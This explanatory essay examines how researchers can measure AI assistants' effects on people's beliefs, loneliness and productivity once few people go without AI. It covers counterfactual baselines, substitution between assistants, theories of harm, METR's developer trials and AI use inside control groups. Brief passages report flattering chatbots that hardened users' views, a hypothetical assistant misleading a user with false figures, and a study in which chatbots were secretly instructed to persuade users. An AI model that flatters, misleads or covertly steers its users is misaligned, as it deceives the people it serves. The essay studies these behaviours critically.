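# Judging AI's influence on people when no AI-free comparison exists

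## What "without the system" can mean

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions and give advice, companion chatbots offer conversation, and recommendation feeds choose which posts and videos people see. To find out how such a system affects people's beliefs, wishes or behaviour, researchers compare what happened with the system to what would have happened without it. A counterfactual is what would have happened if some stated thing had been different, and a baseline is the state or course of events against which researchers measure a system's influence. The comparison is fairly easy while few people use AI, but it gets harder as AI spreads, because fewer people live without it and even they read and hear things that others produced with its help.

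Suppose a woman opposes rent control in January. She starts using an AI assistant, at first for recipes and work emails and later for the news, and by autumn she supports rent control. Her brother says the assistant changed her mind, meaning that without it she would still be opposed. That is a stronger claim than saying she changed her mind after she started using the assistant, since her rent may have gone up over the same months.

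Statisticians have a notation for claims like his. The thing whose effect they want to know, here the use of the assistant, is the treatment. Each person has two potential outcomes: Y(with), her support for rent control if she uses the assistant, and Y(without), her support if she does not. The effect on her is

Y(with) − Y(without)

If her support is 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and would have been 50 without the assistant, the effect is 20 points. Nobody can observe both numbers for the same person at the same time. Experimenters therefore assign people at random to the treatment or to a control group that goes without it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so experimenters can use the control group's average to estimate what the treated group's average would have been without the treatment. This gives an average effect, which doesn't settle whether the brother's claim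 about one woman is true. An average of 5 points could mean that everyone moved by 5, or that a quarter of people moved by 20 and the rest did not move.

### Three readings of "without"

The formula also doesn't specify what Y(without) refers to. The brother could mean that this one assistant is missing while every other AI system remains. His sister would then probably ask a rival's app the same questions and read much the same arguments. The single-system effect is the difference made by removing one AI system while all others stay. For her, it could be close to zero even if AI in general has changed her views a lot.

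He could instead mean that all AI disappears today. She would go back to newspapers and friends, but she would keep what she picked up over the past months, and so would everybody she talks to.

Or he could mean a world that never had AI. In that world she never had the conversations, the reporters she reads wrote without chatbots, and the debate about rents in her city may have gone differently. Only this world is an AI-free baseline in the strict sense that no AI system has affected the person, directly or through others.

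Suppose her support is 70 now, would be 66 if only this assistant were missing, would settle at 60 if all AI vanished today, and would be 45 had AI never existed. The effect is then 4, 10 or 25 points, depending on what "without the system" means. The effects could also differ in sign, because her assistant could have pushed her one way while AI-written material elsewhere pushed her the other. A regulator deciding whether to order one product off the market needs the single-system effect. Someone who wants to know what AI has done to politics needs the total effect, which is the difference between everyone having AI and nobody having it, and must also say whether "nobody having it" means that AI vanished today or that it never existed.

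An experiment can answer this kind of question if it meets three requirements. First, it must specify what people in the "without" condition do and do not have, though statisticians disagree about how precisely. Second, some people comparable to the users must be in that condition. Third, what the users do must not affect what happens to those people.

Surveys of existing users tend to lack a comparable group of non-users. *The Rise of AI Companions*, a study of 1,131 users of companion chatbots, found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship, and that this kind of use was associated with lower well-being. The chatbots may have lowered it, but a thin social life may also have caused both the low well-being and the turn to a chatbot. Comparing these users with sociable non-users cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Headlines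 often overlook this problem. In August 2026, Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reported findings of this sort under the headline *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*. "Worsen" implies causation, which a correlation among users cannot establish by itself.

### The loneliness experiments

Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but the experimenter still has to choose what the control group does, and that choice can decide the result even where AI is easy to avoid. The clearest case is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), later published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*. The team ran the relevant experiment in April 2023, when companion chatbots were still a niche product. In a small survey beforehand, it had asked 42 people which technologies they used to cope with loneliness, and none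 mentioned an AI companion.

The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned each of them a 15-minute activity. Some chatted with a companion bot built on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Others chatted with a stranger (another participant), watched YouTube, or sat alone with no device, person or pet. Everyone rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale. The last column of the table shows the chatbot's change minus each activity's change, a rough estimate of the chatbot's effect compared with that activity. A negative number means the chatbot relieved loneliness more than the other activity did.

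| 15 minutes of | People | Before | After | Change | Chatbot's effect by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.51 | 26.75 | −6.76 | |
| Stranger | 46 | 38.40 | 31.29 | −7.11 | +0.35 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.89 | 28.82 | −3.07 | −3.69 |
| Sitting alone | 58 | 41.19 | 46.10 | +4.91 | −11.67 |

The chatbot lowered loneliness by almost 12 points compared with sitting alone, by less than 4 compared with watching YouTube, and not at all compared with talking to a stranger. The chatbot and the people who used it were the same in all three comparisons. Part of the largest difference arose because people who sat alone for 15 minutes became lonelier.

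The exact numbers should be read with some caution. The groups are small and started from different levels, and the significance tests compare each group with its own earlier scores, not with the other groups. The researchers recruited 601 people but analysed only 227. Most of those excluded had failed comprehension questions, which they answered after the 15 minutes were over. Ben Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, a 2026 essay that relies on these experiments, notes that dropping people because of answers they gave after the treatment can bias the estimates. De Freitas and colleagues report that their results hold when they include those who failed the main question.

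Another group shows how easily groups can stop being comparable. These participants talked to the same software but were told it was a person, and their loneliness fell by 9.87 points, the largest drop of any group. But only 37% of them believed the story, and the researchers kept only those 32 people. People willing to take a 2023 chatbot for a human may differ from others in ways that matter for loneliness, so the remaining group is no longer random.

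In a later experiment with 1,381 people, the control groups had AI too. Everyone talked to a GPT-4 chatbot, but the instructions given to the chatbot differed between groups. Loneliness fell by 8.73 points among people who got a caring companion and by 2.10 among those who got a formal, unemotional assistant. It rose by 0.51 among those whose chatbot would do only arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. Someone who loses the companion but keeps the assistant therefore gives up about 6.6 points of relief, not the 8.73 that a simple before-and-after comparison would give. This 6.6-point difference is close to a single-system effect. It would presumably be smaller if the remaining assistant were friendlier than the one in the study, which was instructed to avoid personal interaction.

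The same researchers also ran a week-long trial in which the control group was given no activity. Its 362 members only reported their loneliness once a day, while 314 others talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes every day. After their sessions, the chatbot users scored about 5.5 points lower than the control group, and the difference was statistically significant on four of the seven days. Loneliness in the control group also fell, by about 1.4 points a day. The researchers guess that the daily check-ins may have felt caring. If they had followed only the chatbot users, they could have credited the chatbot with a decline that happened without it.

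A trial with students came out differently. In Li, Folk and colleagues' *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (2026), first-semester university students did one of three things every day for two weeks: text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive bot named Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that, of the 296 students, only those who texted a person were less lonely at the end. Loneliness fell by around 9% with a human partner and by around 2% with either the bot or journaling, according to figures reported in The Star's *Lonely?* (2026).

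A chatbot reduces loneliness as much as a stranger does over 15 minutes, but less than a stranger does over two weeks. These findings are compatible because De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt right after a chat, while Li and colleagues asked on day 15. In the journal version of their paper, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), De Freitas and colleagues call the effect in their week-long trial "momentary reductions in loneliness". Li's students were also in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after journaling, but the better mood did not lead to less loneliness. A "without" condition therefore needs to specify a length of time as well as an activity. It may also need to specify a kind of person. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the student trial, points out that students have many chances to meet people, and that a chatbot might do more for someone isolated,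 such as an elderly adult.

### Whatever people would otherwise be doing

Tappin says no counterfactual is correct in itself, because different ones serve different goals. Medical researchers usually test a new drug against the existing treatment, since patients would otherwise get that treatment, and a drug that beats a placebo may do no better. But if the goal is to learn what chatbot use does to individuals and society, Tappin thinks the right comparison is "whatever people would have been doing otherwise".

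Much well-known research uses some other comparison. Tappin discusses an experiment, published in *Science*, on chatbots that flatter their users. People who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering bot were surer afterwards that they were right, and less willing to apologise, than people who talked to a bot that did not flatter. In one version, the experimenters had told the non-flattering bot to regard the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The experiment measures the difference between two kinds of chatbot well, but most people in a conflict would otherwise have talked to a spouse or a friend, who may flatter them just as much. A trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot has a similar weakness, because its control group was on a waiting list, and waiting for treatment may itself make symptoms worse.

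The closest evidence for the woman and her views on rent is about political information. In experiments that Tappin reviews, people looked into US crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT, with an ordinary internet search, or not at all. The chatbot and search groups both ended up better informed than those who did nothing, and the researchers detected no difference between the two. In experiments on deliberate persuasion, chatbots likewise shift opinions a good deal compared with no message and less compared with a written one, while comparisons with video ads have given mixed results. The assistant may therefore have made a big difference to what the woman knows if she would otherwise have ignored the subject, but little if she would have spent the same evenings searching the web.

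Tappin's standard seems right for the question he asks, but it is hard to apply because somebody has to find out what chatbots are replacing, and for whom. Digital records miss what people do offline, and people's own reports of their habits are unreliable. A more awkward problem, he adds, is that mass adoption changes the "menu" of alternatives, so the friend you would have called may be busy talking to a chatbot. That is no longer a remote possibility, since OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from September.

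Suppose a lonely man would once have texted somebody, but that person now prefers a chatbot, so without his own chatbot he would sit alone. On the 2023 loneliness figures, the measured benefit of his chatbot rises from nothing to nearly 12 points. He is no better off than when he had someone to text; the measured benefit rises only because other people's chatbots have made his alternative worse. Comparing AI use with "whatever people would have been doing otherwise" gives a sound estimate of what one person gains or loses by using AI today, but not of AI's total effect, because the baseline already includes the effects of everyone else's use.

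Four practices rely on some version of this comparison. Many definitions of manipulation, and the test in the European Union's AI Act, depend on whether a person would have chosen differently without the system. An impact penalty is a term in an AI's objective that lowers its reward for moving the world away from a baseline, so a designer has to choose the baseline first. A person who consents to a system's influence needs some idea of what she would think and want without it. Auditors measuring how a feed or an assistant affects its users have to find or construct a comparison group that doesn't use it.

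## When another system would have had the same effect

Take the woman who came to support rent control, and suppose that three companies offer assistants, A, B and C, which make much the same case for it. Any one of them would raise her support from 45 to 55, and consulting a second would add nothing. She uses A. If A's company withdraws it, she opens B the same evening, reads the same arguments and still ends up at 55. If B is gone too, she opens C. This is substitution, the use of another system or source when the first is unavailable. It makes A's single-system effect 55 − 55 = 0, and the same goes for B and C. Yet with all three gone she would still be at 45, so together they make a difference of 10 points. (The example ignores spillovers, such as what her friends pick up from their own assistants.)

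One way to divide the 10 points is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. As *Shapley Revisited* (2025) explains, it is each player's average contribution over all possible orderings of the players. Imagine the assistants arriving on the market one by one. Whichever comes first raises her support by 10 points, and the later ones add nothing. There are six possible orders, and A comes first in two of them, so its share is

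(10 + 10 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 10/3

B and C get the same, and the three shares add up to 10.

The substitutes may also be weaker than A. If B and C would each raise her support by only 8 points and she uses A whenever she can, removing A leaves her at 53, so its single-system effect is 2 points. Removing only B or only C still has no effect, and removing all three still lowers her support by 10. In the Shapley calculation, A adds 10 points in the two orders where it comes first and 2 in the other four, which gives 28/6, or about 4.7. B and C get 16/6 each, or about 2.7. If B's company then improved B so that it raised her support by 9.5 points, A's single-system effect would drop from 2 to 0.5, even though A and her conversations with it had not changed.

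*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members because it is the only rule that satisfies three conditions. Roughly, the shares must add up to the whole, members in the same position must get the same share, and a member whose added effects are larger must not get less. But it gives B and C 10/3 points each even though she never opened them, and a fourth identical assistant would cut A's share to 2.5. The Shapley value is a convention for dividing responsibility and doesn't measure what A did to her.

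### How interchangeable real assistants are

Most people who use AI chat platforms already have a substitute. In a survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 170 active users had an average of 2.83 platforms, and only 17.6% relied on just one. Substitution was harder a few years ago. When Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, programmers there could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. If many had switched to it, the ban should have had less effect on projects that Copilot covered. *Beyond Code* (2025) found about the same effect on those projects as on others, so it found no evidence of much switching.

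Some users still see no replacement for the system they use. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted the reasons people gave in online posts for wanting OpenAI to keep GPT-4o, an older model with a devoted following. The lack of an equivalent alternative accounted for 17.3% of those reasons. Removing a model could affect someone so attached to it nearly as much as removing all AI would.

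Different AI systems often produce similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. For 100 open-ended requests, the average similarity in meaning between different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82% across pairs of models. Answers paired at random scored between 10% and 20%. Models also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82.

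Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and on which models and questions one picks. These choices matter less for judging whether one assistant could substitute for another. If all three assistants give her the same answer because the question is easy, she can still replace one with another.

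Similar text need not have a similar effect on readers, so experiments on persuasion are more direct evidence. In August 2025 Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, had chatbots argue that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. Compared with people who watched an unrelated video, support rose by these amounts:

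| Chatbot | Rise in support (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 |

If Claude had been unavailable and its users had talked to Gemini instead, the difference would have been 1.5 points, which is small enough to be due to chance. The difference would have been 3.6 points with Grok and 22.4 with no chatbot. These are real figures that correspond to the 2 and the 10 in the example with weaker substitutes.

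Other pairs of models differ more in their effects. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an experiment, run before a longer study, in which 1,000 people either talked to a chatbot that argued against their view of a universal basic income or had an unrelated conversation. DeepSeek V3.2 moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82, so replacing Claude with DeepSeek would have removed about a third of the effect. The longer study found little effect over eight weeks, and the effect of one conversation may not build up in ordinary use.

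All these chatbots had instructions to argue for a side. Assistants that simply give advice differ more. Their political leanings tend to be alike. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a study in which 96.3% of models landed in the libertarian-left quarter of a well-known political test, though it also cites work that finds differences between Chinese and Western models. But assistants act on their leanings differently. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models. On public policy, three of the models adopted and amplified whatever position the user arrived with, one overrode it, and two declined to reach a verdict. Yet all six argued either side at full strength when asked to.

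A campaign that loses access to one chatbot can probably find another that persuades almost as well, but a person who loses an adviser may get quite different advice from the next one. Suppose the woman's support is 55 with A and would be 45 with no assistant, and her only alternative to A would amplify her original opposition and lower her support to 40. Removing A alone would then change her support by 15 points, while removing both assistants would change it by 10.

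### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers and lawyers studied this problem long before chatbots existed. In overdetermination, several causes act and each would have been enough alone, as when two bullets hit a man at once and either would have killed him. In preemption, one cause produces the effect, but a backup would have produced it if the first had not. When the woman uses only A, her change of mind is a case of preemption. If she consults all three assistants in one evening, and any one would have been enough to change her mind, the change is overdetermined. Much of this literature is about harm, so suppose that the assistants changed her mind with misleading figures and that the change was bad for her.

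The simplest theory of harm is the counterfactual comparative account. *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) states it as the view that an event harms someone overall if she is better off in the closest possible world where it does not occur. The closest world without system A is presumably one in which she uses system B, so A did not harm her. The account also implies that neither of the two gunmen harmed the man they shot, which is why overdetermination and preemption are its best-known counterexamples.

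In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) accepts that neither gunman harms the victim, but finds it absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. He attributes this conclusion to a mistake in "moral mathematics", the assumption that only the effects of each single act matter. An act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. The group responsible is the smallest one for which the victim would have been unharmed if all its members had acted differently.

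Another mistake Parfit describes is to credit each person with a share of what a group achieves. Suppose a hundred miners are trapped, and four people are ready to operate the lift that would save them, which takes exactly four. A fifth person could join them or save ten other people alone. If he joins, the ten people die and no more miners are saved, yet his share of the rescue is 100/5 = 20 lives, more than the ten he could have saved alone. The Shapley value also gives him 20, since the five rescuers are in the same position, so it would be a poor guide to his decision. For the same reason, a regulator who wants to protect the woman gains nothing by removing A alone, whatever A's share.

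Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act, and this test also fails for the two gunmen. The NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed from work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, is meant to fix this problem. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that actually existed and together were enough for the result. Each gunman's shot counts as a cause because it is a necessary part of a sufficient set that doesn't include the other man's shot.

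The Halpern-Pearl account, named after the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, does something similar with causal models, which are sets of equations for how each variable depends on others. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) illustrates it with Batman, who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him. But the account allows us to hold other facts at their actual values, including the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. For the woman, we hold fixed that she used neither B nor C. If we then remove A, she stays at 45.

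The approaches come out as follows for the three equally strong assistants:

| Approach | She uses only A | She uses all three |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative account | No assistant harms her | No assistant harms her |
| Parfit's groups | A, B and C together | A, B and C together |
| NESS test | A is the cause | Each is a cause |
| Halpern-Pearl account | A is the cause | The three are jointly the cause |
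| Shapley value | 10/3 points each | 10/3 points each |

For the woman who uses only A, the NESS test and the Halpern-Pearl account fit ordinary judgement best. Only A misled her, because she never read anything from B or C. Parfit's rule also includes B and C, because her outcome would change only if all three systems were absent. In his own examples, though, every member of the group has at least done something to the victim. *Plural harm* raises a broader objection. It criticises later theories built on Parfit's idea and gives reasons to doubt that any appeal to events harming someone "together" can rescue the comparative account.

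The Halpern-Pearl account can also handle the weaker substitutes, because in the version Beckers and colleagues use, every causal claim includes an alternative. Using A rather than no assistant caused her to be at 55 rather than 45, and using A rather than B caused her to be at 55 rather than 53. Both claims are true, and neither gives the only correct measure of A's effect.

### Choosing a default when every alternative is an AI

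Researchers who want AI systems to avoid harm need a definition that a computer can apply. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the comparative account and measure harm against a default action that the user of the definition chooses. If U stands for how well off the person is, the harm in a given case is

max{0, U(default action) − U(actual action)}

averaged over what might have happened under the default. Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both, 80% of patients survive. But half of those killed by the second treatment would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1 deaths per patient, against zero for the first.

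In this example "no treatment" is an obvious default. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing a default, and think there shouldn't be one. If a doctor neglects a patient, for instance, they would compare the outcome with standard care. Preemption also requires choosing whether the backup cause is allowed to act. In their example, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs a moment before Eve would have done so, and the default is that Alice does not rob him. If the calculation lets Eve react, Bob loses his clubs anyway and the harm is zero. If it blocks her reaction, the harm is the loss of the clubs. They regard these as answers to two different questions. For assistant A the two answers are 0 and 10, and the 10 depends on knowing what the woman would think if she did not switch. That is hard to learn when everyone has a substitute at hand, because there is hardly anyone left to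 observe who does not switch.

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of well-being in place of a default action. An act harms someone if it causes her to end up below that level and an alternative would have left her better off. They don't give a method for setting the level, which often depends on custom. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters count on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. In another example, an AI system overlooks a tumour and the patient dies. The family compares the system with a human reader, who would probably have caught the tumour. The hospital replies that the system is more accurate overall, so the fair comparison is with other outcomes under the same policy. If hospitals stop using human readers altogether, custom will favour the hospital's comparison.

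When every alternative is another AI, the default can therefore be a rival assistant, last year's version, or the same assistant with accurate figures. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) needs no neutral default. It compares any two actions and counts a person as harmed if the one that is better on average turns out worse for her. Such comparisons can show which of two assistants is worse for which people. But if A, B and C are equally misleading, comparing A with B gives a difference of zero and leaves out the 10 points they have in common.

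Comparing each new system with the one before it can also give circular results. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, take the existing standard of care as the default and show this with an invented tuberculosis trial. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, yet at least two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. A series of assistants, each no worse than its predecessor by this test, could leave most users worse off than at the start.

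A default level of well-being can avoid both problems, because it does not have to be the result of any product on the market. One could set it at how well off the woman would be with accurate figures, and A, B and C would then all fall short. But whoever sets the level has to argue for what she is entitled to expect from an assistant, because data on what people do without AI would not settle that.

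### Does a zero effect excuse the company?

A's company could argue that the woman would have ended up at 55 without its product, so it has done nothing to her. This is a good argument against withdrawing A, because withdrawal would cost the company money and leave her just as misled as before.

Parfit moved some way towards this defence in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), where he withdrew his appeal to sets of acts and wrote that "the mistake was mine". He now held that, judged by actual effects, neither gunman acts wrongly individually, although the two together do. Blame is a separate matter, and depends on what each man intended and had reason to believe. *Overdetermination and Obligation* also treats intentions as decisive when an act makes no difference, and extends this to liability for compensation and punishment. On either view, a company that set out to mislead its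 users cannot excuse itself by saying that a rival's system would have misled them anyway.

For a company with no bad intentions, the defence is also weaker than it looks, because it assumes B and C are certain to take A's place. If there is a 5% chance that the woman would not have turned to another assistant, the expected effect of A is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points, and A may have millions of users like her. Parfit similarly argues that when people can prevent a harm only by acting together, each of them ought to try if trying requires no sacrifice and there is any chance that enough others will do the same.

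A more basic problem is that the zero comes from comparing A with its absence, when the company could have kept A on the market and given it accurate figures. The woman would then have had no reason to open B and would have stayed at 45. So although offering A made no difference to her, the fact that it was misleading made a difference of 10 points. The existence of a substitute therefore protects the company much less from blame for how its assistant behaves than from blame for offering it.

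This reply depends on her staying with the accurate version. If she finds it dull and leaves for B, A loses a customer and she still ends up at 55. Each of the three companies can then truthfully say that it could have changed nothing alone, and no one is held responsible for the 10 points. (The same problem can arise when designers give each of several AI agents its own impact penalty.) In that market, a regulator would achieve nothing by ordering only A to correct its figures, but would spare her the full 10 points by imposing the same rule on all three companies.

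## Control groups that are no longer free of AI

To claim that assistants A, B and C together moved the woman by 10 points, researchers must know that she would be at 45 without any of them. They would normally estimate that figure from a randomly assigned control group without assistants. Such a group is becoming hard to assemble because some people refuse to join it, and others join but use AI anyway or come across its output. Even people who avoid AI completely live among people who use it.

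### People who refuse to go without AI

The best-documented refusals come from computer programmers. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested how much AI tools speed up experienced open-source software developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and a simulated coin flip decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed afterwards that it had saved them 20% of their time.

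METR began a larger experiment of the same kind in August 2025, with newer tools. It had 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part before, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories (each holding one project's code). METR (2026) published the results in February. In the table, a negative number means tasks took less time when AI was allowed.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
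|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the experiment lacked the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. In a METR survey, 30 to 50% of developers said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One wrote, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", referring to issues that would take 20 hours by hand. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

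Random assignment cannot fix this, because it only applies to the tasks that developers submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI would save one hour on six of them and eight hours on the other four, an average of 3.8 hours. If she submits only the six, the experiment will find an average saving of one hour. METR's data contain a hint of this pattern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), estimated a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers were most likely to hold back tasks of that kind.

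METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also explain some of the refusals. METR concluded from interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI mattered more, but the pay and the tools changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Low pay is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a participant in the better-paid first experiment wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* about holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

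METR has proposed several new designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to comply. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the tasks would no longer come from their real work. METR could also randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers could then no longer hold back the tasks they want to use AI for, but more of them would probably refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise. METR also plans to analyse records of ordinary work, improve its questionnaires and test what AI agents can do on their own. These methods don't require a control group, so they avoid the refusals, but they also don't directly compare work with and without AI.

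METR measured working time, not beliefs, but an experiment on beliefs would have the same problem, because people are refusing to give up AI whatever researchers are measuring. Suppose researchers ask people who discuss politics with an AI assistant to stop for two months. Those who rely on it most would be most likely to refuse, so the results would describe people who rely on it less.

The direction of the error would be harder to predict than for programmers. Developers held back tasks on which they expected AI to save a lot of time, so the experiment probably underestimated the savings. People who refuse to give up an assistant presumably refuse because they find it useful or pleasant, not because they expect it to change their minds. They may be unusually open to its arguments, or they may have adopted its views long ago, in which case another two months would change little.

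Researchers can avoid refusals by letting everyone keep AI. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* gave all 3,160 participants a chatbot and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week with it. For some participants, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against their view of a universal basic income whenever the topic came up naturally. The others had the same chatbot without those instructions. After eight weeks, the instructions had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations.

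This comparison is a good way to find out whether a company could secretly steer its users. But both groups used the ordinary chatbot, so any effect it has cancels out, and the result is not evidence that using a chatbot has little effect on political views.

### Controls who use AI anyway

Suppose an assistant raises support for rent control by 10 points. Experimenters tell the control group not to use one, but 60% of its members do. Support then rises by 10 points in the treated group and by an average of 6 in the control group, so the experimenters find a difference of only 4. Statisticians have a standard correction, which is to divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in the share of people who received the treatment:

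4 / (1 − 0.6) = 10

The correction also works when people in the treated group miss the treatment. In the eight-week experiment, only 60% of those whose chatbot had the hidden instructions had a conversation that mentioned a basic income. If the instructions had no effect on the other 40%, the effect on those 60% was about 0.034 / 0.6 = 0.057 standard deviations, which is still small.

But experimenters can use the correction only if they know how many people in each group used AI, and if AI did not affect the people who didn't use it. The correction also becomes unreliable when nearly everyone uses AI. If 95% of the control group used it, the experimenters would divide by 0.05, and an error of half a point in the measured difference would become an error of 10 points in the result.

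Finding out who used AI is difficult even in a short online task. Crowdworkers, who do small paid jobs on the internet, take part in many surveys and experiments. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33 to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk used a language model to summarise a scientific abstract. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated that 27.6% of workers on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants, used one when there were no restrictions. When the researchers directly asked workers not to, and showed the text as an image so that it couldn't be copied, the estimate fell to 15.9%. Asking workers whether they had used AI was unreliable. Of the 31 whose answers showed strong signs of it, such as leftovers from ChatGPT's web page in the pasted text, only 11 admitted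 it.

More recent estimates vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in summer 2025 about privacy and drones. They found signs of AI-written answers from over 80% of participants on Mechanical Turk, under 10% on Prolific, and nobody in a Prolific group they had asked to avoid AI. A study described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as probably not written by a human, and around 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for that study and has not let outside researchers examine its detection tool.

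Other measures give higher figures, even for Prolific. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a Prolific study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text, though people can do this for reasons other than using AI. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that about a third of roughly 800 Prolific users said they had used language models for at least some of their survey work.

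A careful experimenter can therefore probably keep most people from using AI during a five-minute survey. But to study political influence, the experimenter would have to ask people to avoid AI for weeks, at home and at work, where nobody records their keystrokes.

Participants may also use AI without meaning to, because search engines now include it. In METR's first experiment, developers could still use search engines when AI was off limits, and Becker and colleagues note that these "sometimes use AI under the hood". The control condition therefore reduced AI use but may not have eliminated it.

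This matters more when search is the only comparison. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,147 people in the UK to research political topics with a chatbot or a search engine. Participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 before and after their research. Research improved their ability to tell true statements from false ones by 0.26 on the statistical model's scale. The chatbot group improved by 0.02 more than the search group, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. That interval includes a difference half as large as the whole benefit of doing research, although the researchers treat the result as no difference.

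Luettgau and colleagues call the search condition "no-AI", yet they acknowledge that most search engines now offer AI features such as summaries of the relevant websites. They don't report blocking these summaries or recording who read them. If many people in the search group read them, the experiment partly compared one AI system with another, which could help explain why the results were so similar. The experiment would still show that people learned about as much from a chatbot as from the search engines of the time, but it would be weaker evidence of how much they would have learned without AI.

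### AI's words in human speech

Many people still don't consult chatbots. In a February survey of 5,119 US adults (Pew Research Center, 2026), about four in ten said they used chatbots to search for information, and 13% said they used them to get news. Researchers could recruit a control group from people who don't consult chatbots, but these people still read and hear what chatbot users write and say.

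The clearest sign of this so far is in vocabulary. Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words, such as "delve", far more often than people did. A rise of such words in writing is weak evidence that people's own language has changed, since writers may be pasting in ChatGPT's text. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) therefore studied 824,634 podcast episodes screened for unscripted conversation.

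Researchers used a synthetic control to estimate how often speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. The control was a weighted mix of other words whose combined frequency had followed that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in science and technology podcasts about 44% more often than the synthetic control predicted. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common.

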